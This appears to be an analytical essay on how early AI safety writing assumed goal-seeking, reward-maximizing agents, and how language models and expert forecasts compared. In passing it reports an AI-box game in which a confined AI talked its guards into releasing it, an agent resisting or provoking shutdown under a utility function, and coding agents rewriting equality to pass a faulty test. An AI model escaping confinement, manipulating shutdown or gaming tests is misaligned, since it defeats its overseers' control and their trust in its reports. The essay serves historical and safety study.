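In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They examined ways to control it and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

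Karnofsky complained that people writing about oracle AI imagined an agent with goals that had to be confined, whereas his tool had no goals. The danger comes from those goals, because an oracle that wants its answers to be correct has reasons to do more than answer. It could use more computing power. It could also make the world simpler and easier to predict, or steer its users towards easy questions, as Bostrom warned in his 2014 book. It could do some of this with words alone, since people act on what they read. Yudkowsky had earlier tested a related idea by playing a confined AI in text conversations, and he persuaded some of the volunteers guarding him to let him out. Even a perfectly obedient oracle would give enormous power to whoever asked the questions.

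Some people argue that an oracle can't exist without goals. Their argument, which appears in *Oracle AI*, is that an intelligent system must select a few correct beliefs from many incorrect ones, and any process that does this is optimizing, with correct belief as its goal. This argument uses "goal" very loosely. Training a language model selects for correct predictions, but it doesn't follow that the trained network will act to make its predictions come true.

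The oracle is the early proposal closest in form to a chatbot. Both answer questions and affect the world mainly through their readers. But the oracle's designers expected to control a dangerous goal, while the makers of chatbots had to work to get consistent behaviour of any kind. The chatbot makers also put their systems on the internet, where millions of strangers could question them.

### Many services, or no fixed goal at all

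Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that superhuman ability might not belong to any single system. In 2015 he outlined a way to keep AIs specialized. In 2017 he privately told Everitt, Lea and Hutter that AI tools could do more and more of the work of developing AI, until the whole process was superhumanly capable without any agent in it. They reported this in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

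The full version appeared in January 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler objected that writers on superintelligence had borrowed an idealized model of human decision makers and applied it to systems quite unlike minds. His slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, summarize the argument. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks that AI can automate. If it does, the technology will improve the process that produces it, and people will be able to order a new service for almost any purpose. General intelligence is then the ability to develop services on demand, and no single machine has to have it. Agents would be "a class of service-providing products", a phrase quoted in the reference entry *Comprehensive AI services*. A company could sell an agent if customers wanted one, but progress would not depend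 on agents.

Under Drexler's model, a hospital planning its staffing would order a forecasting service, a scheduling service and perhaps a third to check the other two. Each would have a narrow job and limited time and computing power, and none would have a goal that depended on what happened after its job was done.

Bostrom had already replied in 2014 that the tasks in a modern economy are so varied, and change so quickly, that writing special software for all of them would take too long. Software that could learn new tasks for itself would be far more valuable. Everitt and colleagues added in their 2018 review that competing organizations might be unable to resist building a general agent, and that a system of specialized tools might have the properties of an agent even if none of its parts did. Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after conversations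 with Drexler, praised his ideas but doubted many of his conclusions.

Language models settled part of this dispute. Bostrom was right about breadth, because a single network learned to translate, summarize and write code without anyone having to commission each service separately. Drexler was right that a broadly capable system need not have a lasting objective, and that developers could sell agency as a feature. Four years later he still thought his abstract model fitted well, but admitted that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* records that he also said he had never meant to dismiss worries about agents, whose importance he called "assumed, not debated".

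Drexler still thought of intelligence as competence at tasks. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) rejected even this in *Open Ended Intelligence*. Most AGI theorists start with an agent and a goal, then ask how well the agent does. Weinbaum and Veitas asked how a system comes to be an agent at all, and identified intelligence with that process of self-organization. A child's interests and abilities, for example, form together, rather than the abilities developing to serve a list of objectives the child was born with. On this view, a system may pursue a reward for a while, but that isn't what makes it intelligent.

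The idea that goals might appear during learning, without anyone specifying them, fits a language model better than Legg and Hutter's definition does. But the theory included little about which systems would come first or how to build them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a project to build general AI, quotes an admirer who called the conception satisfying but partly impressionistic.

### Acting as a person would approve

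Paul Christiano, a researcher trained in learning theory, acknowledged that most people expected goal-directed machines, but he proposed a different design in 2014. The website Arbital carries his essay as *Approval directed agents*. The agent estimates how highly its user, after thinking at length, would rate each available action, and then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a program to deal with complaints. A program whose goal is to reduce the number of complaints might hide the complaint form. An approval-directed program would estimate that the shopkeeper would rate that step badly, and would write an apology instead. It would resist being switched off only if the shopkeeper would approve. It can still plan ahead, but only because a thoughtful user would rate a well-planned action more highly.

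Christiano grouped this design with others in which the machine imitates what a person would do or learns what they want in the short term, and called them all "act-based" agents. All of them face the problem that a person can't reliably judge the actions of a system that knows much more than they do. He proposed making the overseer more capable along with the system. In the version that he, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested on small algorithmic problems in 2018, the overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the overseer combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round begins with the improved model.

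Yudkowsky doubted that such systems would be robust. Christiano reported in a comment on Arbital that the objection was about how a program that predicts people would generalize. Suppose the simplest rule that fits a person's recorded choices is that they always take the option with the most of some good thing. In familiar situations, the rule predicts the person correctly. But a more powerful system will face options that no one has ever had, and the rule may then select something the person would find appalling.

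Of the people in this section, Christiano came closest to anticipating how developers would later tune language models, and he worked on the method himself. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used an early form of RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 human comparisons between pairs of short video clips. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. The method ran into the difficulty he had worried about, since, as Gwern notes, human raters are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers.

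He did not forecast where the abilities would come from. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* assumes a powerful RL algorithm, and the simulated robot began with random movements. Language models instead went through long training in predicting text, which is already a kind of imitation of people, before they were trained on human ratings.

### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, forecast that most learning would come from predicting any part of the input from any other part. In a lecture at the main conference on neural networks in December 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake, with this predictive learning as most of the cake, learning from human-labelled examples as the icing, and RL as the cherry.

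The argument compared how much information a system gets from each kind of training. An agent that plays a whole game of Go and learns only whether it won receives at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories for a photograph carries about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that predicts the next frames of a video has to get many details right, which LeCun put at millions of bits per example. A large network has millions of adjustable parameters or more, so such sparse rewards can't determine them all.

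One reply from RL researchers was the success of AlphaGo Zero the next year, though few tasks can be simulated as perfectly as Go. The roboticist Pieter Abbeel answered at the 2017 conference with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, while presenting a method that treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. A robot arm that pushes a puck to the wrong spot has still learned how to push it to that spot, so every attempt yields a useful reward.

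LeCun's proportions describe well how an AI assistant is made, with a great deal of prediction, some labelled examples and some RL. But his main example was video. He hoped that a machine would learn how the physical world works by watching it, then use this knowledge to plan towards an objective. He didn't foresee that the training data would be text, or that prediction alone would produce something people could use.

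### Compressing text as a test of intelligence

In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess a passage of English letter by letter. From their guesses he estimated that, after a hundred letters of context, each new letter carries only between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. People guess well because they know spelling, grammar and what the writer is likely to mean.

Good prediction can shorten a file. If the sender and the receiver run the same predictor, the sender can give likelier words shorter codes. A word with predicted probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all", with a probability of 0.44, would take 1.2 bits, and "that", with 0.08, would take 3.6. Developers train language models to minimize this same quantity, except for the base of the logarithm, so a model that predicts a text better also compresses it better.

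The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed in 1999 that text compression could serve as a test of AI. The argument starts with a perfect predictor, one that knows how probable any piece of human writing is:

P(answer | question) = P(question followed by answer) ÷ P(question)

If a question has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the same question followed by a certain answer has a probability of 6 × 10⁻²¹, then people give that answer 60% of the time. A machine that draws its replies from these probabilities will answer as people do, so it will pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney concluded that perfect compression is at least as hard as passing the test.

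Legg and Hutter described this argument in the same 2007 paper in which they tied intelligence to reward. A year earlier, Hutter had offered a prize of up to €50,000 for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The two views were compatible because his ideal agent, AIXI, needs a predictor as well as a planner, and the prize was for progress on the predictor. A pretrained language model is roughly the predictor without the planner.

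Well before 2019, some people argued that predicting text well enough would require general intelligence. Their conclusion holds only for a near-perfect predictor, and the argument doesn't show what an imperfect one could do. By Legg and Hutter's figures, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character and people needed about 1, but nobody could say whether a program that needed 1.2 would hold a conversation or produce slightly better gibberish. The Hutter Prize also steered entrants away from the approach that later worked. Its rules counted the size of the decompression program, so a network with billions of parameters would have been too large to win.

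Others thought text was important but did not expect that predicting it would be enough. Jilk (2017), cited in a 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues, argued that a general AI would need a command of concepts and language to access human knowledge, so progress with language would be a sign that AGI was near.

The first experimental hints came from OpenAI. In 2017, its researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network learned to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to. In June 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model learned to predict the next word in several thousand unpublished books. After further training on labelled examples of each task, it beat earlier results on 9 of 12 data sets, covering tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers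 tested the network on several tasks without those examples, its scores rose steadily as it got better at predicting books.

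## How much of the safety literature assumed a reward-maximizing agent

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that people who worried about AI took a utility maximizer for granted. He had one small institute in mind, but over the next six years Bostrom's book was widely read, researchers at Google and OpenAI began writing about safety, and the field produced its first research agendas and literature reviews. Whether the complaint fits this larger body of work depends on which assumption you look for. A writer can assume an agent without saying where its objective comes from, or assume an objective without expecting anyone to train the system by RL.

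### Ten works from 2008 to 2018

The sample below consists of ten works that later safety researchers cite. It is a sample and not a count of the whole literature.

Three of the ten have already come up: Omohundro's paper on AI drives (2008), the paper on oracle AI by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its goal is to make paperclips. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) notes that Bostrom defined a superintelligence only by how far it outthinks the best human brains and deliberately left open how it works.

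The next two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In MIRI's agent-foundations agenda (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein concentrated on the mathematics of good reasoning, including how an agent should choose between actions and how it should treat mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. An example is deciding what odds to accept on a bet about the 50th digit of π before calculating it.

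In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a utility maximizer with a shutdown button, and Burden summarizes their result. If shutdown is worth too little to the machine, it will stop people from pressing the button, and if shutdown is worth too much, it will provoke them into pressing it. A value in between encourages gambling. Suppose shutdown is worth 5, a safe plan is worth 6, and a risky plan yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. The risky plan alone is worth only 5. But if the machine can get itself shut down whenever the plan is about to yield 0, it will receive 10 half the time and 5 the other half. That averages 7.5, so it will choose the risky plan over the safe one.

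The other five works date from 2016 or later, when machine learning researchers took up the subject. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. The same year, Jessica Taylor and colleagues wrote a second agenda for MIRI, about aligning highly capable machine learning systems. Everitt and colleagues, whose 2018 review is also in the sample, grouped this MIRI agenda with others meant to turn rather lofty questions into concrete machine learning problems.

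*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes small grid environments that DeepMind researchers built to test RL agents. In one, a box blocks the way, and the agent earns reward only for reaching its goal. The researchers judge the agent by a second score, which it never receives. This score is the reward minus 5 if the box ends up against a wall, or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent can't undo those moves. Suppose a short route earns 42 and leaves the box in a corner, while a longer one earns 40 and leaves the box where it can still be moved. An agent that maximizes reward takes the short route, so its second score is 32 instead of 40.

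*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then using RL to train an agent to score well on it. One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Grading whole novels would take users far too long, so a second agent, trained the same way on easier tasks, summarizes the plot for them and checks the prose.

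| Work | System assumed | Training by RL? | Source of the objective | Running example | Language and non-agent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro (2008) | Goal-seeking system of any design | Not needed | Taken as given | Chess-playing robot | Covered only if they seek goals |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) | Confined oracle, at least as intelligent as a person | Not needed | Designers, who may fail to control it | Machine that answers questions | The whole subject |
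| Bostrom (2014) | Superintelligent maximizer | One possibility | Designers, who can easily get it wrong | Paperclip factory | One chapter compares oracles and tools with agents |
| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | Ideal rational agent | Not needed | An open problem | None; abstract puzzles | Not among its main problems |
| Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) | Utility maximizer | Not needed | A utility function | Shutdown button | Outside its subject |
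| Amodei and colleagues | Mostly an RL agent, sometimes a supervised learner | Usually | A function the designer writes or can consult | Office-cleaning robot | Speech systems rated low-risk |
| Taylor and colleagues (2016) | Highly capable learning system | One method among several | Training data and feedback | None throughout | Imitating people is one topic of eight |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | RL agent on a grid | Yes | A reward function that leaves something out | Box-pushing and similar small worlds | No focus on language |
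| Everitt and colleagues | Rational agent, with AIXI as the ideal | Not needed | An open problem | None throughout | One short subsection |
| Leike and colleagues | RL agent | Yes | A reward model learned from the user | Novelist, academic researcher | Language as a channel for instructions and feedback |

Choosing works that safety researchers cite favours the tradition those researchers belong to. It leaves out Karnofsky, Gwern and Drexler, and includes Christiano only as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the literature looks less divided than it was. It also leaves out people who worried about existing systems, such as Henderson and colleagues, whose 2018 paper discussed dialogue programs that offend or harm the people they talk to. The ten works are not independent opinions, since Everitt worked on three of them, Soares and Fallenstein on two, and Bostrom on two more.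 Published papers may also differ from what the same people believed and said informally, which matters for the dispute over the vase below.

### Systems that act and systems that only write

Kenton and colleagues reviewed much of the same literature in 2021 and concluded that researchers had mostly had delegate agents in mind, often ones whose actions were physical. They put *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and the 2018 review in this category. The cleaning robot is typical, because the harm comes from what it does to the office. Kenton and colleagues thought researchers had paid too little attention to harms such as a program misleading someone in conversation.

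They suggested that the neglect came from a belief that systems limited to language couldn't do much damage. Amodei and colleagues had written that systems which only give people a recommendation, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with machines that control industrial processes, where people may not be able to correct a mistake in time.

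Kenton and colleagues were introducing a paper on language systems, so they had some reason to stress how little others had written about such systems. But the sample supports their claim. The only work in it that is mainly about a system confined to answering questions is the oracle paper, which assumed a machine of at least human intelligence, whereas Kenton and colleagues also wanted to include the weaker models that already existed.

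Their verdict isn't about RL, however, because they sorted systems by what the systems can do, not by how they were trained. Their "language agents" included both GPT-3, which had learned to predict text, and RL programs that play text adventure games. They also admitted that the line is blurred, because a developer can connect a language model's output to a machine.

Everitt and colleagues gave views that reject the goal-seeking agent two paragraphs of their 2018 review, in subsection 2.5, "Alternate Views". The first mentions Drexler and the criticism by Weinbaum and Veitas, and the second explains why people might build agents anyway. Elsewhere they called the rational-agent framework "pervasive" in the study of AI, and pointed out that it assumes a clear boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which a robot that is part of the world doesn't have. They still organized almost everything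 else in the review around this assumption.

### A model, a forecast or a claim about the limit

"AI is an agent" can mean at least three things in these texts, and each needs different evidence.

Treating the system as a reward-maximizing agent may be a modelling assumption, a convenient way to think through a problem. Economists similarly treat a bakery as a profit maximizer, though they know the baker sometimes gives bread away. Language models may make such an assumption less useful, but they don't refute it.

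It may instead be a prediction that the first broadly capable AI systems will be agents. Chatbots are direct evidence against that prediction.

The expectation may instead be a claim about the limit, that any sufficiently powerful system would be an agent, whatever came before it. A chatbot well below that level is weak evidence either way. Early systems therefore can't refute the claim, but its defenders can't cite them as support either.

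Amodei and colleagues openly made a modelling assumption, focusing "for concreteness" on RL agents or supervised learners (which learn from labelled examples). They wrote that other kinds of system were possible and would probably raise similar issues. The small grid worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* were also simplified models, and nobody expected a dangerous AI to operate in one.

Leike and colleagues argued that RL is general enough to describe nearly every economically valuable task that someone can do on a computer. But RL's terms can also describe a chatbot's work, so this generality is little evidence of how developers will build the first capable systems.

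But both groups also made forecasts. Amodei and colleagues listed three trends that made their problems more pressing: the growing promise of RL, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. They were right about autonomy in the long run, but the first broadly capable systems were closer to the kind they had rated less dangerous.

Leike and colleagues made a more specific forecast when they compared their method with imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do. They judged that imitation was unlikely to compete with other ways of training agents in the longer term, for four reasons:

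1. Experts have to supply the examples, which may be expensive.
2. Much of the thinking behind a difficult piece of work doesn't show in a person's actions.
3. Copied behaviour may not carry over to new situations.
4. A perfect imitator is only as good as the people it imitates, apart from being faster and more consistent.

The first reason did not apply to language models, because experts had already written an enormous amount of text for other purposes. The third was much less of an obstacle than it looked. The second and fourth are stronger and help explain why developers later added RL. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that imitation might be a stepping stone, by producing research assistants that help with alignment, and they called it a strong alternative to their own plan. Their forecast was about the longer term, so they did not rule out imitators coming first.

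They had also seen value in existing text and video, but for a different purpose. They thought this material held useful information about human intentions, and suggested training on it without labels as one way for a reward model to learn that information. They also estimated the cost of the alternative, paying people to annotate it. All the films longer than 40 minutes in a large online database come to about 500,000 hours. If annotating an hour of film takes ten hours of labour at $10 an hour, annotating them all would cost $50 million.

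In another passage they speculated that alignment might become easier once agents could do a broad range of real tasks, if those tasks had already taught them concepts such as fairness and cooperation. This is close to what later happened with language models. The idea appears in a paragraph about how much feedback a reward model would need, which suggests it was a small part of their plan.

The older works mostly make claims about AI at the limit of capability. Omohundro wrote about sufficiently advanced systems of any design, and Bostrom about machines that outthink people in practically every field. MIRI's first agenda and its work on the shutdown button are also about what an ideal agent would do. Everitt and colleagues combined this kind of claim with the modelling assumption. They warned that researchers could only guess at the technology behind a future AGI, and then reasoned about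 it using AIXI and instrumental goals.

Readers could easily confuse what training selects for with what the agent seeks. Roff's *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), which criticized hopes for "beneficial AI", argued that if AI relies on RL, it will reason like a hedonistic act utilitarian. Such a person judges each act by the pleasure it brings, and the AI would put reward in the place of pleasure. From the mathematics of maximization, Roff concluded that the AI will inevitably seek more and more reward. But the mathematics describes what training selects for. The agent in the first section that kept gathering keys it couldn't use had also learned from reward, and it wasn't seeking reward when it gathered them.

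### Whether the vase was the problem

Amodei and colleagues gave the example that later caused the most argument. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. The robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. But the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

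In 2019 Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov used a similar household robot to introduce their research in a blog post. They wrote that systems trained by RL care only about what the reward function mentions, and that people easily forget to mention things that should stay as they are. They said they weren't discussing the separate problem of unfamiliar circumstances. Even a robot that coped with those would go wrong if its reward function was too simple.

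Matthew Barnett brought up this post in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He imagined that by 2029 someone builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks nothing, respects ordinary moral norms and lets its owner switch it off. Anyone who took the 2019 post at its word, he argued, should then conclude that researchers had solved a substantial part of the problem. Barnett predicted that many people on the forum would instead say the hard part had always been machines far more intelligent than people. He asked why, if so, hardly anyone had said in advance that the household cases would be easy. The post itself had presented them as a problem and tried to solve it.

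He argued from an imaginary robot but also from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which usually understood what people wanted and did it. A commenter in the same thread recalled thinking in 2019 that behaviour this good might require elaborate new methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Ordinary RLHF with a careful supervisor turned out to be nearly enough.

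Several people replied that the distinction between household robots and superintelligence was older than language models, and cited *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post by the researcher Alex Turner (forum name TurnTrout). *Worrying about the Vase* proposed making an RL agent avoid side effects by giving it a list of acceptable kinds of change and penalizing it for causing any other. Turner was fairly confident that this would help with safety in the short to medium term, but doubted that it would hold up for much more capable systems.

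Abram Demski of MIRI answered that the method might help with "housecleaning robots" but not obviously with superintelligence, and would probably stop working somewhere between the two. If the penalty covered only immediate effects, the agent wouldn't be penalized for vases that fell over after it had finished. If it covered long-term effects, the agent might cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill him, because a living patient would go on to cause changes that aren't on the list. Demski didn't object to the vase as an illustration, but he worried that many methods of this kind would make people feel safe when they weren't.

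This comment shows that at least one MIRI researcher drew the distinction before there was a chatbot whose behavior needed explaining. Barnett replied that it didn't answer his question, because Demski had said that researchers should look for solutions that still work at high levels of intelligence, which is different from predicting that the lower levels would be easy. Barnett remembered many people saying the first and few saying the second. Another participant pointed to a 2019 list of about 30 sources of AI risk, in which this problem was only part of one entry. Barnett answered that the list was unranked and that the entry was third.

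A reply on behalf of MIRI cited *The Value Learning Problem*, one of the papers that set out its first agenda. The paper warned that machines might understand perfectly well what people want and do something else, just as humans know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway. Barnett accepted that MIRI had expected machines to understand people. But he argued that GPT-4 also acted on its understanding, and he saw nothing in the paper that had predicted this would be easy.

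Other defenders of the older view have pointed to Bostrom's book, which describes a future in which AI systems run trains, cars and household robots and become more reliable as they become more intelligent, until one is powerful enough to stop cooperating. On that account, weak systems should be expected to behave well, and their good behaviour is poor evidence about strong ones. Bostrom made this prediction in advance, so Barnett's argument fails against Bostrom. But the prediction also fits almost any record of good behaviour, so a forecaster who relies on it gains little credit when AI systems behave well.

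Shah replied that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought of the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimize, which was clearly wrong in hindsight. He believed he had become less worried about it by around mid-2019. He also advised against reading too much into papers and posts written for machine learning researchers, because reviewers objected to work motivated by AGI. He had heard of one reviewer who called a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because they didn't believe in AGI.

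If Shah is right, published papers overstate how much their writers cared about cleaning robots and understate how much they cared about superintelligence. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the papers in the sample, particularly the conference submissions. But Shah's point doesn't fully support the claim that the vase was only ever a stand-in. Amodei and colleagues, who introduced it, said that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They thought the problems they described would matter more as AI advanced, but they were writing about modern machine learning systems, so Barnett's reading is correct for them at least.

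The problem may not have gone away. Barnett was writing about chatbots, but the coding agents described in the first section, which rewrote "equals" to get past a faulty test, did something much like knocking over the vase. They met the literal requirement and ignored what the designer had left unsaid.

### Separate answers for agent, objective and RL

Nearly all the works in the sample assumed an agent. Nine of the ten are mainly about systems that act, and the tenth is about an oracle whose motives its designers must control. None takes a capable system without goals of its own as its main case, although Bostrom gave such systems part of a chapter and Everitt and colleagues gave them two paragraphs. About half the works examine what follows if a very powerful agent exists, which doesn't require believing that the first capable systems would be agents. Some of the writers did believe this,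 though. One participant in the LessWrong thread, who still defended MIRI's basic argument, said he had assumed that intelligence and agency were much more closely connected than they now appear to be.

An explicit objective was also a common assumption, but its source changed. In the earlier works, the machine has a goal or its programmers write one. In 2018, Leike and colleagues assumed that nobody could write down what users want, and proposed learning it instead. They still kept the learned objective in a separate reward model, and expected that anyone who understood this model would know what the agent was optimizing for. Developers later used reward models to train chatbots, but a finished chatbot doesn't use the reward model when it answers.

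Leike and colleagues knew that an agent might not optimize the reward it received. They used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward an agent was given and the reward it appeared to pursue, and listed possible causes such as too little exploration during training. Strict reward maximizers were therefore rarer in the sample than a casual reader might think. Burden notes that most machine learning systems maximize something, because training minimizes their expected error. By that standard a language model is a maximizer too, so the assumption hardly excludes anything.

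Training by RL was the least common of the three assumptions. Three of the ten works treat it as the normal method, and all three date from 2016 or later, after DeepMind's successes with Atari games and Go. None of the five earlier works depends on it. The phrase "reward-maximizing agent" combines the theorists' idea of a maximizer with the machine learning researchers' idea of reward, and few of these works contain both in full.

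More people may have expected RL than the texts suggest. In his reply to Barnett, Christiano wrote that his main picture of advanced AI in 2018 and 2019 resembled AlphaZero, or AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*. Although he was working on RLHF for language models at the time, he had expected RL to use the large majority of the computing power, and he said he had been wrong.

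## How surprising capable language models were

Christiano's admission was about the route to advanced AI, since he had expected RL to use most of the computing power. Other people were surprised by how early language ability came, by the models' lack of a stable goal, or by how easily users could direct them. Someone could be right about one of these and wrong about another. Matt Mahoney, who proposed text compression as a test of AI in 1999, had no reason to be surprised that predicting text led to language ability, but he hadn't said when it would.

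### When language ability came

The best dated evidence comes from a survey of machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, starting two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed them on when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Of the researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded, and between 24 and 52 of them considered each task. AI counted as able to do a task if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year.

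Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts in two ways. One version asked when a task would have an even chance of being feasible, and the other asked how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers should match but often don't. For writing a song good enough for the US top 40, the median answer to the first version was ten years, but in the second version the median chance of it being feasible within ten years was only 27.5%. The published dates average the two versions, so a difference of two or three years between forecast and outcome may mean little.

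Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked which tasks AI systems had publicly accomplished by February 2023. He used only the answers that named a year. The table shows both sets of forecasts and his verdicts for ten of the 32 tasks.

| Task | Even chance by (both versions averaged) | Even chance by (asked for a year) | Done by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
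| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert who can search the internet | 2023 | 2021 | Yes |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2026 | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a person | 2024 | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | Yes |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | 2023 | No |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 | No |
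| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2051 | No |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time | 2022 | 2021 | No |
| Outscore professional testers on every Atari game | 2025 | 2026 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2022 | No |

Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been done by his cut-off, when the forecasts implied about nine. The researchers were close on the total but wrong about which tasks would come first. They had given eight tasks at least an even chance by then, and four of those had been done. The four not done were three video-game tasks and folding laundry. The researchers had given each of the other six completed tasks less than an even chance. Five of those six consist of producing words or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of question, and explaining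 a move in a game.

He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and shuffling the forecast dates among the tasks raised the score to 0.31. Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, but someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen could have scored about 0.21 by giving every task a 31% chance. His method is somewhat unfair to the experts, because he rounded many of their probabilities down, but there's little sign that they knew which abilities would arrive early.

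Some of the verdicts are debatable, and Levermore put the true total between 7 and 15. He counted only public achievements, so a game that no well-funded laboratory attempted counts as a failure, even if one could have mastered it in a year. His cut-off also fell weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, which can write a competent school essay. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, about 25 years earlier than forecast.

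So in 2016 machine learning researchers already expected a good deal of language ability within about ten years, and most of it came a few years early. That is a much smaller surprise than people suggest when they say nobody saw language models coming. But the researchers forecast each of the 32 tasks separately. Nobody asked them whether a single system would manage a dozen of the tasks, and language models seemed new largely because one system could do so many things.

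Forecasts made after GPT-3 also underestimated language models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. They had not expected about 50% on MATH until 2025. The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and web pages about mathematics. On a test of recognizing deliberately distorted images, the best system did worse than they had forecast. Like the 2016 researchers, they expected too little progress on text and too much on something else, even though they already knew what GPT-3 could do.

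The longer-range forecasts changed late. Grace and her colleagues also asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the researchers gave it an even chance by 2061. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a survey of a similar group in late 2019, after OpenAI had released GPT-2. Respondents had brought forward several near-term milestones, but their estimate for high-level machine intelligence was still 2060, under a slightly easier definition. In the 2022 round, two years after GPT-3, the estimate was 2059.

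In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the even-chance date fell to 2047. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, found that most of the narrower milestones had moved earlier as well. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, the date was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop were time that had passed since the 45-year forecast, and the other 19 came from researchers expecting an earlier date.

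A change of 19 years suggests that the field as a whole was more surprised than the short-range forecasts imply. Some of the change may come from who answered. The 2016 survey went to authors from two conferences, while the latest went to authors from six venues, and only 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. The wording of the question also matters. In the latest survey, the even-chance date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than the date for doing every task, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference.

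None of these forecasts concerns goals. A system would succeed at the essay task whether it wrote a good history essay to win over its reader or because such essays look that way. A forecaster could be right about every date in the table and still not know whether the resulting system would have any goals.

### The route: prediction before RL

The 2016 survey had no question about how engineers would build these systems, but one of its tasks gives a hint of what people had in mind. For the Python task, Grace and colleagues supposed that the system would have to work out the program from only a description of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard method. Language models write quicksort easily, partly because their training text contains it many times over. Levermore's verdict is fair to someone who wants a sorting program, but language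 models did not gain the ability in the way the question described.

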